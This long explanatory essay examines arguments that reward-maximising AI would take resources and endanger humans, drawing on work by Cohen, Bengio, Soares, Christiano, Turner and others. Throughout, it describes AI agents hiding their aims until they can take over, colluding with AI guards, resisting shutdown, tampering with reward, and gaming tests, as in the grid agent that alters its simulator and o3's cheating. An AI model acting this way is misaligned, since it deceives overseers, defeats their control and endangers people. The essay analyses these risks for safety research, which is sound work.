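In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model a universe made up of separate regions to examine whether an agent would take resources from a region it has no interest in. They built the model, which Thorstad criticised for leaving out moral motivation, partly to answer people who expected a powerful AI to leave humanity alone.

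A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions by the agent in a region that needs some resources to start with but eventually replaces all of them and produces more, as solar panels eventually generate more energy than it took to make them. The agent is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there changes its utility.

The main theorem is that if resources from a region of this kind would let the agent do better elsewhere than it ever could without them, every optimal strategy takes resources from that region. Slight concern for people would not be enough to protect them, because the result still holds if the agent cares a little about the region, provided that the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose by ruining the region.

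Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a "Bit Universe", in which each region is a row of cells containing 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain one unit of energy, which permanently turns the cell into an X. It can also spend one unit to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Its utility is the number of 1s, weighted by how much it values each region. For example, there might be two regions of four cells each, with the agent valuing only the first.

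| | Region it values | Region it is indifferent to | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 1 1 | 0 |
| Best result without touching the second region | X X 1 1 | 1 0 1 1 | 2 |
| Best result overall | 1 1 1 1 | X X X X | 4 |

If the agent can use only its own region, it has to burn two cells to fix the other two. If it can use the second region as fuel, it can fix all four. The outcome is the same even if the second region's pattern, 1 0 1 1, matters to somebody. That person might not be better off if the agent valued the second region too, because it would then want 1s there and would burn or overwrite the 0.

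If the first region had started as 1 1 1 1, the agent would have had nothing to spend energy on. Burning the second region would still have been optimal, but so would leaving it alone. The theorem therefore applies only to goals that leave room for improvement. A reward-maximiser has such a goal even when its reward is capped, because its expected reward can always be improved as long as h is above zero.

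In the model, the agent also trades with people only as long as trade brings in more than force or other means would. The model's biggest simplification is that the agent's actions can't fail. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that their agent is more or less omniscient, and nobody in the Bit Universe resists it. An agent that runs no risk will empty a region for a single bit. If the attempt could fail, the agent would have to weigh it in the same way as the bid for resources above.

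A newer formal result predicts catastrophe without assuming that the AI needs resources. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers objectives that score only the outcome, not the actions that led to it. It proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective of this kind brings about a catastrophe unless its designers have given it a prohibitively large amount of information about what they want. Random behaviour is safe in the paper's model. A humanoid robot with an untrained network, for example, falls over and lies there, whereas a superintelligent robot that maximised an arbitrary function of its camera images would rearrange the world to increase that function's value.

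One of their examples is a coding agent that runs software for an electricity grid and earns reward for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. This creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout, even though the agent has acquired no extra resources. So a fixed objective can be dangerous even if the resources premise is false.

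The theorem does less to support the resources premise. Marklund and colleagues count an outcome as catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between the value of an uninformed policy and the value of competently pursuing an arbitrary objective. They assume that the second value is far below the first. The resources premise is one explanation of why that might be so, and anyone who doubts the premise can doubt the assumption for the same reasons.

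### How much there is to take

The amounts of energy within physical reach are enormous compared with what people now use.

| Source or use | Power in watts | Multiple of human energy use |
|---|---|---|
| All human energy use | About 2 × 10¹³ | 1 |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | About 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | About 9,000 |
| Total output of the Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | About 20 trillion |

Earth intercepts less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that an AI able to collect the rest could still have reason to use Earth, because an agent can take both. To show that it would leave Earth alone, one would have to show that stripping the planet would use more resources than it yields. They think this is hard to argue, since each square metre of land receives on the order of 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds a further 10⁸ joules or so in plants and other living matter.

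The second of those figures means that all the life on an average patch of land holds only about ten days' worth of the sunlight that falls there. Burning all the life on land would supply people's present energy use for roughly 25 years, but would not power a solar-system-sized project for even a second. Sunlight, and the ground to collect it on, would be far more useful to an AI than our bodies or forests. But people need that sunlight too, and the University of Oxford's summary mentions growing food among the things the agent would leave no energy for.

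An agent that already had the rest of the Sun's output would gain very little by taking Earth's share. If its return rose in proportion to its energy, that share would justify at most about a one in two billion risk of losing everything it had. But humans might pose an even smaller risk to such an agent. To spare us, it would also have to leave a gap in its solar collectors to let sunlight through to Earth. It would lose less than a two-billionth of its energy through the gap, but a strict maximiser wouldn't give up even that much without getting something in return.

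The resources available in space are even less reassuring because an AI built on Earth would start with what is here. It would need factories, fuel and launch sites on Earth before it could collect anything in space, so our resources would be most valuable to it at the beginning, when it had no others.

Whether anything could use energy on the scale of the Sun's output is a question for what Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) call exploratory engineering, the study of technologies that are compatible with known physics but don't yet exist. *Eternity in six hours* is about how easily a civilisation could spread between galaxies, rather than about rogue AI, and its aim is to sharpen the puzzle of why we see no aliens. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that people will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature, including self-replication, and to automate any task. On those assumptions,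 size alone doesn't make a project impossible. Even a planet could be taken apart, given enough time and energy, and equipment that can build more equipment.

"Eternity in Six Hours" proposes using material from Mercury to build solar collectors in orbit round the Sun. Machines would launch the material from the planet's surface, then use energy from the collectors to launch more, so the project would grow faster and faster. The paper estimates that starting to colonise the entire reachable universe would take about six hours of the Sun's output, equal to some 13 billion years of human energy use at the present rate.

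In *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, the blogger thequantummilkman puts the plan's timetable at about 31 years and the energy needed to pull the planet apart at 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun gives out in about 80 minutes. He also found that the plan would overheat Mercury. Towards the end, the collectors would send a large part of the Sun's output to the planet. If all of that energy arrived and turned into heat, the surface would reach about 97,000 kelvin, while the most heat-resistant material known melts at around 4,000. Depending on how hot the machinery could run, heat would start to limit the work after about two decades, and finishing would then take decades to millennia longer. Smaller bodies such as asteroids would be easier to keep cool, but the whole asteroid belt has less than a hundredth of Mercury's mass.

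The heat problem would delay an agent's use of more matter and energy more than it would remove the reason to acquire them. An agent that doesn't discount future rewards would lose little by waiting a thousand years for a planet's worth of solar collectors. Nobody has built a machine that can copy itself from raw rock, and this matters much more for the safety of people on Earth than the heat problem does. Armstrong and Sandberg expected such machines to become available over the next few millennia.

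### Why not set the reward to 1 and stop?

To many people, it seems more natural that a machine clever enough to conquer the solar system would find the register that holds its reward, set it to the maximum and then do nothing. In a 2018 tweet, the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach named this idea the "Lebowski theorem", after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. It states that no superintelligent AI will bother with a task harder than hacking its own reward function. *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* describes the tweet as tongue-in-cheek, but others have made the same argument seriously.

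*The Lebowski theorem charitable reads of anti AGI x risk* sets out the usual reply, which is that an advanced agent would know what its goal really was. A machine that wanted to win at chess would see that editing its tally of wins does not win games. This reply may work for a paperclip machine, but it doesn't help defend the reward version of the argument, because the signal premise implies that the agent *would* edit the tally.

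Defenders of the reward version have to say that hacking is only the first step, and Cohen does. The hosts of Hear This Idea suggested to him that changing a line of code must be easier than building a world-spanning defence. He answered that the comparison didn't matter, because the agent would have to do both. An agent that had set its memory cell to the maximum would still predict that somebody would shut it down the next day.

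The objection also relies on the word "harder". A reader commenting under the Lebowski post asks whether the argument assumes a lazy AI. People stop working when they have enough because they find effort unpleasant. A reward-maximiser has no such reason to stop, so it does more work whenever that would raise its expected return by any amount.

Whether an agent does better by hacking its reward without protecting the hack depends on how much it discounts future reward. Suppose honest work earns 0.8 an hour indefinitely, while an unprotected hack earns 1 an hour for three days, until the operators notice and switch the machine off for good. An agent that cares equally about each of the next million hours can expect 800,000 from honest work and 72 from the hack, so it won't touch the register until it can defend it. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 per hour, honest work is still better, by 80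 to about 51. With γ at 0.9, the hack is better, by 10 to 8. The two are equal when γ is about 0.978.

Below that point, the Lebowski theorem is roughly right about this agent. It will take its three days of perfect reward and not try to survive the fourth. Cohen accepts that a sufficiently short-sighted agent shouldn't behave as he fears, but he sees no reason to expect developers to build only short-sighted ones.

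An agent that plans further ahead would need much more than physical security. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* mentions electricity and replacement parts, which today come from power stations, mines and chip factories that depend on much of the human economy. Cohen and Hutter wrote in 2020 that stable control of the reward could plausibly require control over all existing infrastructure. That would be true even if every human were friendly to the agent, because chips wear out.

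A subtler version of the objection is that the agent could alter its own forecasts so that it felt certain of being safe, or erase its memory of every step on which it received less than 1, instead of guarding its reward. One of the hosts suggested erasing the memories, and Cohen replied that no model of the world that fits the agent's past experience would count this as a way to get more reward. The agent has to judge a change to its forecasts using the forecasts it already has, and these predict that operators could unplug it just as easily if it felt certain of being safe.

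The reply assumes that the agent understands its situation well enough to see this. A system that could edit its own program before it understood the program might disable itself by accident and become harmless. The objection also holds in any world without threats. The grid in the *AIXIjs* demonstration has no operators or comets, so once the agent has altered its sensors, it has nothing left to protect.

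Even a machine that did switch itself into bliss could first build a second AI to guard it, as another comment on the Lebowski post points out, and the guard would have good reason to keep working. A machine that sits still is also worthless to the people who paid for it, so they would switch it off, block whatever shortcut it had used and try again. Each blocked shortcut would leave the next machine with only the hacks that take more planning.

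## Why humans would be in the way

An agent that always had a use for more matter and energy might still leave people alone if they could not hurt it and had nothing it wanted. The conflict premise is that people could hurt it or would have something it wanted, and the capability premise is that they would lose the resulting struggle. How badly they would fare depends on whether the agent treated them as a threat to its reward, as rivals for energy and land, or as material.

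### Threats, rivals and raw material

The grower who owns the greenhouse is a threat to the heating agent because she can unplug it, take the candle away from the thermometer, or rewire the circuit so that it gives less reward. The agent can prefer a future in which she can't do these things even if it doesn't dislike her and she has no plans to do them. Her ability to interfere accounts for part of the agent's hourly risk of losing its reward, and a good lock on the door might be enough to remove that part.

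Even people who had lost all power over a machine would still compete with it for resources, because they need to eat. In his interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen described an agent that puts all the energy it can get into a fortress around the process that supplies its reward, while people want some of that energy to grow food. He called this "a bad game to lose". Here too, the agent could harm people without being hostile or touching anyone. Nate Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, pointed out that if an AI enclosed the Sun in solar collectors, life on Earth would freeze. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied under the post that rapid industrialisation might wreck the climate as a by-product, which he thought more plausible and more important. That would take a great deal of industry but no exotic technology.

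Using people as material, as in Yudkowsky's line about atoms, would take far more advanced technology, because the agent would have to turn a human body into something worth more than the effort of collecting it. Soares compares this to cows, saying that one big reason people haven't taken them apart for spare parts is that nobody can yet reassemble the parts into anything more useful than a cow.

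Even with the technology, an AI would gain little from the matter in our bodies. All living people weigh roughly 400 million tonnes, about one part in fifteen trillion of the Earth. *On Eating the Sun* notes that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, and that the theoretical limit on a computer's speed rises with its energy, most of which is in its mass. A strict maximiser might eventually use our bodies too, but it would probably have other reasons to kill us before then.

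All three roles appear in the argument set out in *Extinction Risks from AI*, by Kovarik and colleagues. An agent with a flawed goal has reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it can dismantle almost anything for resources. People depend on those surroundings and on their own bodies. They would probably object even to disruption they could survive, which gives the agent a reason to get rid of them first. The paper takes no position on whether the argument is correct. It considers only the limit of arbitrarily powerful optimisation, so it does not estimate how capable a system would have to be before any of this happened.

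### Hiding until it can win

The agent has reason to see people as a threat long before it tampers with anything. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that the prospect of tampering with its reward is enough to give an agent motives for self-preservation and deception. Its operators would stop it if they caught it tampering, so it has to keep running and conceal its aim until it can take control of its reward safely.

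Bengio and colleagues add that the reward available after a takeover might be so large that, until then, the agent would care about ordinary reward only as a way to avoid suspicion. Suppose honest work earns 0.8 a step, and the agent expects a chance to seize its reward in 10,000 steps, after which it would earn 1 a step for a million steps. Success would earn it 200,000 more than honest work would over those million steps, while honest work during the wait would earn 8,000. Leaving aside the risk of getting caught, the agent would give up all 8,000 for any plan that raised its chance of success by more than 4 percentage points.

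This motive depends on how much the agent values distant rewards. With a discount factor of 0.999, a reward 10,000 steps away counts for less than a twenty-thousandth of its full value, so the agent would do better to work on its assigned task.

A patient agent might cause no visible trouble until it could take over the world. One of the interviewers suggested to Cohen that somewhat less advanced agents might cause smaller catastrophes. He doubted it, because an agent that did anything alarming without taking over would be switched off and lose its long-term reward. If he is right, ordinary testing has limited value. Testing an agent that has no chance of taking over reveals little about what it would do if it had one, and giving it a real chance could end in disaster. Cohen later led a group of researchers who called for governance that addresses "AI systems that cannot be safely tested",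 according to *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where he was a research fellow.

Some such agents might act before they were certain of winning. Bengio and colleagues point out that an AI that knows its developers will replace it with a newer version could have an urgent reason to act against people, even if it wasn't certain that its plan would work. By the earlier arithmetic, an undiscounted agent that was likely to lose its reward within a year or so would accept even a 99% risk of failure. Developers replace their models often, so a world with many reward-maximisers should see some clumsy, unsuccessful attempts before any successful one. People would then have some warning, if they recognised the attempts for what they were.

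### Whether it could win

Cohen and colleagues split the capability premise into the last two of their six assumptions. Assumption 5 is that if no conceivable theoretical argument could rule out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough range of actions can probably achieve it. Here, the achievement is lasting control of its own reward. Assumption 6 is that a sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in any game that can be won.

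Assumption 5 sounds too generous on its own. No theorem rules out a person taking over the world by telephone, but nobody expects it to happen. The assumption is more plausible when an AI can act in many different ways. Bengio and colleagues observe that the leader of a large organisation could now do the whole job remotely, so restricting an AI to the internet limits it less than it might seem. The AI could hack computers, pay people to carry out tasks, and try to influence politicians. Kovarik and colleagues list ways an agent could get round restrictions on its actions: acting through people or institutions, building tools or copies of itself, dismantling whatever enforces the restriction, and doing something the designers never thought of. None of these is guaranteed to work, but anyone who rejects assumption 5 for a particular system has to explain why all of them would fail.

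Assumption 6 is close to a definition. Cohen says it amounts to accepting that "dangerously advanced AI", meaning AI that could take over the world if it wanted to, is a coherent idea. He makes no claim about machines only as clever as Einstein, and he thinks the more advanced kind could be many decades away. He gave a 5% chance that assumption 6 would fail for at least 1% of the extremely advanced agents that people might run without precautions, and a 15% chance that assumption 5 would fail for at least 10% of them.

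This makes the assumption hard to dispute but limits what anyone can infer from it. A much better chess player wins from an equal start, but not necessarily after giving away a queen and both rooks. Humans would start with control of the power stations, armies and chip factories. One of the interviewers also reminded Cohen that large, well-organised groups have tried to take over the world and failed. So "more advanced" must mean advanced enough to overcome that disadvantage, and being better at forming hypotheses or planning experiments may not be enough.

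The physical part of the handicap would be the hardest to overcome. Bengio and colleagues accept that until robots are as common and dexterous as people, a rogue AI would need human industry for its electricity and hardware. If it killed the people who supplied these, it would soon lose its reward. It could still gain power over people before such robots existed, but it would have to keep enough of them alive and working.

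Present systems fall well short of assumption 6. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, September 2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. To do so, AI would need to be far better at planning far ahead without human help, hiding its actions, evading human oversight, getting into systems that control things in the real world, and preventing people from switching it off. Axios also mentions recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously, so developers can't assume that these abilities will stay out of reach.

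### What it would cost to spare people

The best-known objection to the conflict premise is that a powerful AI would lose very little by sparing humans. In his reply to Soares, Christiano guessed that killing humanity would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Sparing people would mainly delay the AI, which would have to expand slowly enough to keep the Earth livable, but he guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. He also argued that people would pose little threat by then, since even a moderately advanced civilisation could use less than a trillionth of its resources to bring the chance of serious trouble from humanity below one in a billion.

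Because sparing humans would take so few resources, Christiano concluded, even a very slight preference for or against human survival would decide whether an AI did it. Human societies have many slight preferences of this kind. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he thought most societies would spend far more than that on protecting the environment, helping aliens, or respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist.

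Yudkowsky answers that being able to spare something is no reason to give it up. In *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* (2024), he compares the tiny share of the Sun's light that Earth needs to $77 of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion, which Arnault won't give you just because you ask. Yudkowsky and Soares defended the same conclusion in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

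The comparison is fair within limits, but it doesn't answer Christiano's argument, which requires only that one of an AI's many preferences favour us. Arnault refuses most strangers, but he presumably spends $77 on many things that don't increase his fortune. Yudkowsky's claim is explicitly about superintelligences that "don't care about you", and some of the discussion under his post concerns this condition.

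Soares and Christiano disagree mainly about how likely an AI is to care slightly about people. Soares thinks that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, and to keep caring as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. He also thinks that an AI that cared about something *like* people might replace us with an improved imitation, which he counts as killing us. Christiano replies that preferences form in messy ways, that most minds probably don't have simple and coherent ones, and that he knows of no plausible account of AI psychology on which anyone could be confident that an AI would be completely indifferent to people.

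Christiano's objection, like Thorstad's point about moral motivation, doesn't apply to a reward-maximiser, which by definition doesn't care about anyone even slightly. If real systems do have messy preferences, that is a reason to doubt the agency and signal premises, but not the conflict premise.

A narrower form of the objection applies to a reward-maximiser. If it gains so little by killing people, even a very small practical reason to spare them would be enough. The agent might learn something from studying them, or worry about how other powerful beings would respond. Christiano suggests it might even suspect it was in a simulation run by somebody who rewards AIs that treat a defeated humanity kindly. Suppose killing everyone would raise its total reward by one part in ten billion. If it saw even a one-in-a-billion chance that all its future reward depended on sparing them, it would expect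 to lose more by killing them than it gained.

But equally remote possibilities support the opposite conclusion. Soares observes that humans who have built one superintelligence might build another, which could be a real problem for the first. He thinks it would be easier to take people apart than to monitor them well enough to prevent this. A commenter disagreed, arguing that several superintelligent guards for each person would use little energy compared with what it takes to keep that person alive. The premises don't determine which of these considerations matters more, because nobody can estimate a one-in-a-billion effect on the plans of a machine that doesn't exist.

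Sparing humans would also take a small share of an AI's resources only after it had spread into space, because at the start it has only the Earth. Christiano thinks that humanity is most likely to die in a conflict between powerful AI systems. Developing a few days faster would gain an AI civilisation as a whole almost nothing, but it could give one competitor a much larger share of the resources.

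### Trade and the risks of fighting

Assumption 6 is about games that somebody can win, but not all games have a single winner. Two sides that would both lose heavily from a fight can often do better by making a deal. The legal scholar Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein have proposed giving AI systems basic legal rights, such as the rights to own property and make contracts, so that peaceful trade would be worth more to them than conflict.

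A reward-maximiser would choose between a deal with humans and an attack by comparing their expected returns. Suppose a deal would give it 90% of the return from total victory, and a failed attack would leave it with nothing. It should keep the deal as long as its chance of winning is below 90%. A better deal would raise that threshold, and anything that makes people harder to beat would lower its chance of winning. As the earlier calculation showed, fighting over resources is a poor bet for an agent that is already secure, and a reliable deal could be one source of security.

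Such a deal is weak because the agent will reconsider it whenever the odds change. Bengio and colleagues expect it to last only until the AI can take over. They compare it to peace between two nuclear powers, which can hold while each is able to destroy the other, but not once one of them finds a way to strike safely. In the example, the agent would attack if its chance of winning rose from 85% to 95%. Legal rights would not prevent this unless something could still enforce them against the stronger party.

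An agent that can do everything better than we can might still gain by trading with us, because leaving some jobs to us would let it concentrate on others. But people need land and energy to live, and the agent would have to compare what we produce with what it could do with those resources. Horses could still pull carts after the car was invented, but as Soares points out, their numbers fell dramatically, and many of those that remain are kept because people like them. He expects an AI to stop trading with us once it can rearrange our atoms into a better trading partner. Rearranging us would take the same advanced technology as using people for material, but the agent could stop feeding us much sooner.

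Trade therefore protects people most while AI still depends on them, as it does now. Whether that protection could last longer depends on how quickly machines replace human labour and whether the balance of power lasts long enough to build institutions that a more capable AI could not simply ignore.

### Other AI systems as guards

In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen argues that using other AI systems to guard an advanced AI would do little to protect people, because the guards would share its incentives. Guards no more advanced than people would make little difference, and much more advanced ones would also want to take control of their own rewards. The agent they were guarding could offer to run a program that would take over the world and give all of them the maximum reward forever, as long as they didn't raise the alarm. Cohen sees no reason for them to refuse. Adding more layers of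 guards doesn't help, since the same offer would tempt every layer.

Cohen similarly thinks that two equally advanced agents would have little to fight about, because a defence against comets would protect both rewards, and most of what either built would be useful to the other. When one interviewer suggested giving the second agent the goal of thwarting the first, Cohen thought this would be unstable. He compared it to two people throwing basketballs at the same hoop from opposite sides, with everyone's safety depending on the balls colliding in mid-air every time.

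This argument assumes that the guards are themselves far-sighted reward-maximisers. An offer of endless reward would not tempt a guard that cared only about its next few rewards, or one that did not pursue reward at all. Developers who feared this kind of collusion would therefore want guards whose motives were quite different from those of the system they were watching.

Even a far-sighted reward-maximiser might have a reason to refuse the offer. Suppose it receives a reward of 0.8 a step for honest oversight, expects this to continue indefinitely, and would get nothing if it joined a plot that failed. It should join only if it is more than 80% confident both that the plot would succeed and that the winner would keep its promise. If the operators gave it 0.99 a step, it would need to be more than 99% confident.

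The stronger agent might not keep its promise to the guards, because it would no longer need their silence once it had won. A deal that depends on a balance of power protects a weak AI no better than it protects people. Cohen might reply that the winner would need almost none of its resources to keep a guard's reward at its maximum. But the same might be true of sparing humanity, and the case for expecting the worst rests entirely on the premise that a strict maximiser would not give up even a small amount of resources without gaining something in return.

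The two cases would differ if AI systems could make binding commitments to each other that they couldn't, or wouldn't, make to people. Cohen's imagined offer is a program, which the guards could perhaps inspect before agreeing. Bengio and colleagues suggest that advanced AI systems might cooperate more easily than people do, thanks to fast communication, better reasoning about one another, or tools for examining each other's workings. It is unclear whether a weaker system could verify the intentions of a much stronger one, a problem that people who oversee AI also face.

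Friendly AI systems might not be enough to protect people either, because an attacker that strikes first can have an advantage that the defenders' intelligence can't easily cancel. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI that secretly prepares a contagious and lethal virus. Friendly AI systems might design a vaccine quickly, but trials, manufacture and distribution could still take months or years. Meanwhile, many people would die, and the attacker could release more viruses.

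### Loss of control, mass death and extinction

One critic told Cohen that he could follow the argument from the six assumptions to the claim that an advanced agent might interfere with its reward, but not to the claim that this would be catastrophic. The critic is right about the logic. Under the first four assumptions, an agent would discover that controlling its reward signal would get it more reward, and the last two make it likely that the agent could gain that control. For a catastrophe to follow, the agent must also have a use for resources that people can't live without, and it must do better by taking those resources than by leaving them alone or making a deal. Cohen does argue for this when he says that the agent would direct all available resources to protecting its reward. The resources and conflict premises make these steps explicit so that critics can examine them separately.

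"Catastrophe" can also mean several things. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* is about AI systems that disempower humans entirely and bring about a future that has little to do with anything people value. That could happen without anyone dying. The table shows what each outcome would require of a reward-maximiser.

| Outcome | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Loss of control: people can no longer switch the agent off or change its reward | The agent pursues its reward signal far into the future, sees people as a threat to it, and is able to disarm them |
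| Mass death: most people die | The agent also takes the energy or land that they live on, or kills them in the struggle for control |
| Extinction: nobody survives | The agent also gains more by removing the last survivors than by ignoring, using or keeping them |

The premises support loss of control most strongly, since it requires only that people pose a threat and that the agent can end it. Mass death is a plausible further step if the agent keeps expanding on Earth, because the resources premise gives it no reason to stop when people start to go hungry. Extinction depends on the tiny gains and losses that Soares and Christiano disagree about. A strict maximiser would kill the last survivors for any net gain, but the premises do not establish that there would be one.

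Estimates from people who take the danger seriously show the same gap between the outcomes. Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50%. Another commenter under Soares's post at first gave a 50% chance that a misaligned AI that took over would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that, if it did, it would kill everyone. Together these imply about a one in three chance of extinction after such a takeover. The commenter later lowered the estimates to perhaps 40% for the death of more than half of humanity and 20% for the death of more than 99%. Soares does not rule out that a few people might survive in a small corner of the AI's domain, but thinks this matters little compared with losing the rest of the future.

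These are guesses about misaligned AI in general, and the commenter's guesses partly reflect a hope that AI systems would be slightly cooperative or kind. There would be no reason to hope for that from a pure reward-maximiser, so anyone who shared the commenter's reasoning should expect worse from it.

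## Whether trained AI systems pursue reward

The argument so far concerns an ideal agent that pursues reward by definition. Developers build a modern AI system by training a neural network until it scores well, not by writing in a goal like this. A network that scores well may or may not pursue the score itself, and the signal premise holds for trained systems only if some of them do.

### Reward as a cause of habits

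The best-known objection comes from Alex Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorems. In 2022 he argued that trained networks do not generally try to optimise reward. Reward changes the network during training, but the network need not have reward as a goal or even represent it.

Turner had in mind a family of training methods known as policy gradients. In the simplest version, the network tries an action, the training program adds up the rewards that follow, and it then adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour, written θ) by

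Δθ = α × G × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the network takes action a in situation s, and the term with ∇ is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely. G is the return after the action, and α is a small constant that sets the step size. A high return makes the action much more likely in similar situations, while a return of zero leaves the network unchanged. The training program applies G from outside, after the action, so the network need not receive it as an input, whereas AIXI receives every reward as an input.

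Suppose the greenhouse agent is a network of this kind. On cold nights when it happened to switch the heater on, the circuit sent 1s, so training strengthened whatever in the network had led from a low temperature reading to switching on the heater. After enough nights, it reliably switches the heater on when it is cold, perhaps without representing the 1s at all.

Turner gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in the bin. By the time the robot is clever enough to understand the button, training has already given it motives to do with rubbish. If it pressed the button itself, it would become more inclined to press the button and less inclined to collect rubbish. It leaves the button alone because that change would be a loss by its present standards. Turner thinks people usually avoid wireheading for much the same reason.

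Turner disputes the argument that training must produce something that wants reward because it selects for high reward. Evolution selected our ancestors for spreading their genes, yet that is not what people mainly want. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever always accompanies it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a certain object, which is the only red thing around, training equally favours wanting reward, wanting the object and wanting red things.

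Turner accepted that AIXI would seize its reward, but denied that real training produces anything close to AIXI. He has since withdrawn his argument that a network starts out with no thoughts about reward, so training would have none to strengthen until other motives were well established. A language model has already read about rewards, graders and badly behaved AI before reinforcement learning begins. Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that standard training won't by itself produce a system that puts the reward signal first.

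### Whether high reward requires trying for it

In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen concedes that a chess program could collect superhuman amounts of reward while trying only to win at chess. He denies that an agent could do the equivalent if it had to learn what earns reward as it went, like his imagined player of one unfamiliar video game after another. His opponents had told him that such an agent could start with a rough idea of what counts as success in a game and then refine it, as people do. Cohen thinks this concedes his point, because if reward is the measure of success, finding out what causes success and doing it is the same behaviour as finding out what causes reward and doing it.

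Cohen also rejected the comparison with people. He took his opponents to believe that all human motives come from reinforcement learning, and replied that some, such as sexual attraction, are plainly innate. If evolution gave us many of our goals directly, our indifference to wireheading is weak evidence about a machine that learns only from reward. A commenter under the essay objected that the theory Cohen was criticising does include reward circuits built by the genes. Whoever is right about the brain, Cohen's point also weakens his own case when applied to language models, because they don't learn only from reward either and get much of their character from imitating human text.

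The same commenter described a monk who knows that narcotics would feel more rewarding than any meditation but refuses them because they would change what he wants. So an agent could understand where its reward comes from and still not pursue it. Likewise, a game-playing agent might chase high scores because it is competitive. Cohen answered that the motive makes no difference. Even without knowing Edward Snowden's motive, we can predict what would happen if he tried to enter the White House.

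But the motive matters once cheating is possible. As another comment points out, a player that wants to win doesn't want points it got by cheating. It behaves like a reward-maximiser only if "reward" excludes anything gained by cheating. This player would never cheat by putting a sheet of paper in front of the camera, however well it understood the effect.

Cohen has therefore shown that a very capable general agent must be *able* to work out what earns reward, but not that it would pursue reward from any source. Objections from critics such as Turner are weakest where training has already rewarded cheating. Some language models have cheated in training and earned reward for it, and a model that refused to cheat would have scored lower on the same tasks.

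Even if Turner is completely right, the button may not be safe. He quotes Quintin Pope, whose conversations with him shaped Turner's argument, as saying that an AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop anyone from using it to change its goals. Controlling the button would be an instrumental goal like the ones Bostrom listed, and the danger would resemble the one in the paperclip version of the argument.

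### Different motives with the same score

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, treat the dispute as a question about which motives survive training. On their model, a motive gains influence over a network's behaviour to the extent that it causes behaviour that leads training to strengthen that motive. The model allows for both Turner's account of reward and the possibility that the network ends up wanting reward.

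Their example is a coding model whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from another AI model. The model's actions affect the test results and the score, which determine the reward, and the reward determines which motives keep their influence once the model is in use. Motives aimed at any point in this chain can survive. A model might want to pass tests, which comes before the reward, or want the reward itself. It might also want something far in the future that it can bring about only if training leaves its motives in place.

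Whether training preserves a motive can depend on what the model is able to do. Suppose a model wants a high number in the log file where the developers record its reward. If its best plan is to pass the tests, training will reinforce the motive, because passing them raises both the real reward and the number in the log. But if the model learns to edit only the log, training will not reinforce the editing, because it leaves the real reward unchanged.

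A flawed reward puts the motive the developers intended at a further disadvantage. For example, one of a task's ten tests might mistakenly require a wrong answer.

| Motive | What the model wants | Tests passed | Likely behaviour after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intended one | A program that does what the user asked | 9 | Does what users ask |
| Reward-seeking | A high reward on the current task | 10 | Probably acts as if a grader may still be scoring it |
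| Scheming | Something much later, such as power or paperclips decades from now | 10 | Seeks lasting power when it has the chance |
| A mixture of habits | Many narrow things, such as making visible tests pass | 10 | Depends on the habits, and may be much like its behaviour in training |

A *schemer* here is a model that performs well in training so that it will have influence afterwards. A schemer, a reward-seeker and a model with a good enough mixture of habits all get the same score, so the reward can't make training favour one over the others.

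Other considerations have to settle which motive training produces, and they point in different directions. Reward-seeking and scheming are both simple in that a single motive covers every task. There are many more possible schemers than reward-seekers, since almost any long-term goal can motivate scheming. But a schemer has to reason that reward will serve its long-term goal, and if that reasoning never changes what it does in training, the reasoning may disappear and leave a plain reward-seeker. Habits are quicker than either because they require no reasoning about graders. But they fail in unfamiliar tasks, where training will favour a motive that still works. If developers use only a handful of scoring methods, however, one habit for each may be enough. Mallen and Shlegeris mention a model trained by Anthropic researchers that aimed to reward hack when it wrote code but behaved well in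 conversation.

The intended motive could also persist even though it scores lower. Training doesn't push models to the best possible score, and many probably finish it without trying some of the exploits that would have raised their scores. A model penalised early in training for a crude exploit might never try a subtle one. Mallen and Shlegeris admit that if training depends heavily on accidents of this kind, their theoretical model won't help much in predicting the results.

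Training could also change a model's beliefs instead of its motives. An honest model that keeps losing points on the mistaken test might conclude that the developers want the wrong answer. This explanation doesn't fit o3's cheating in METR's tests very well, since o3 could say that users would not want what it had done.

### The length of an episode

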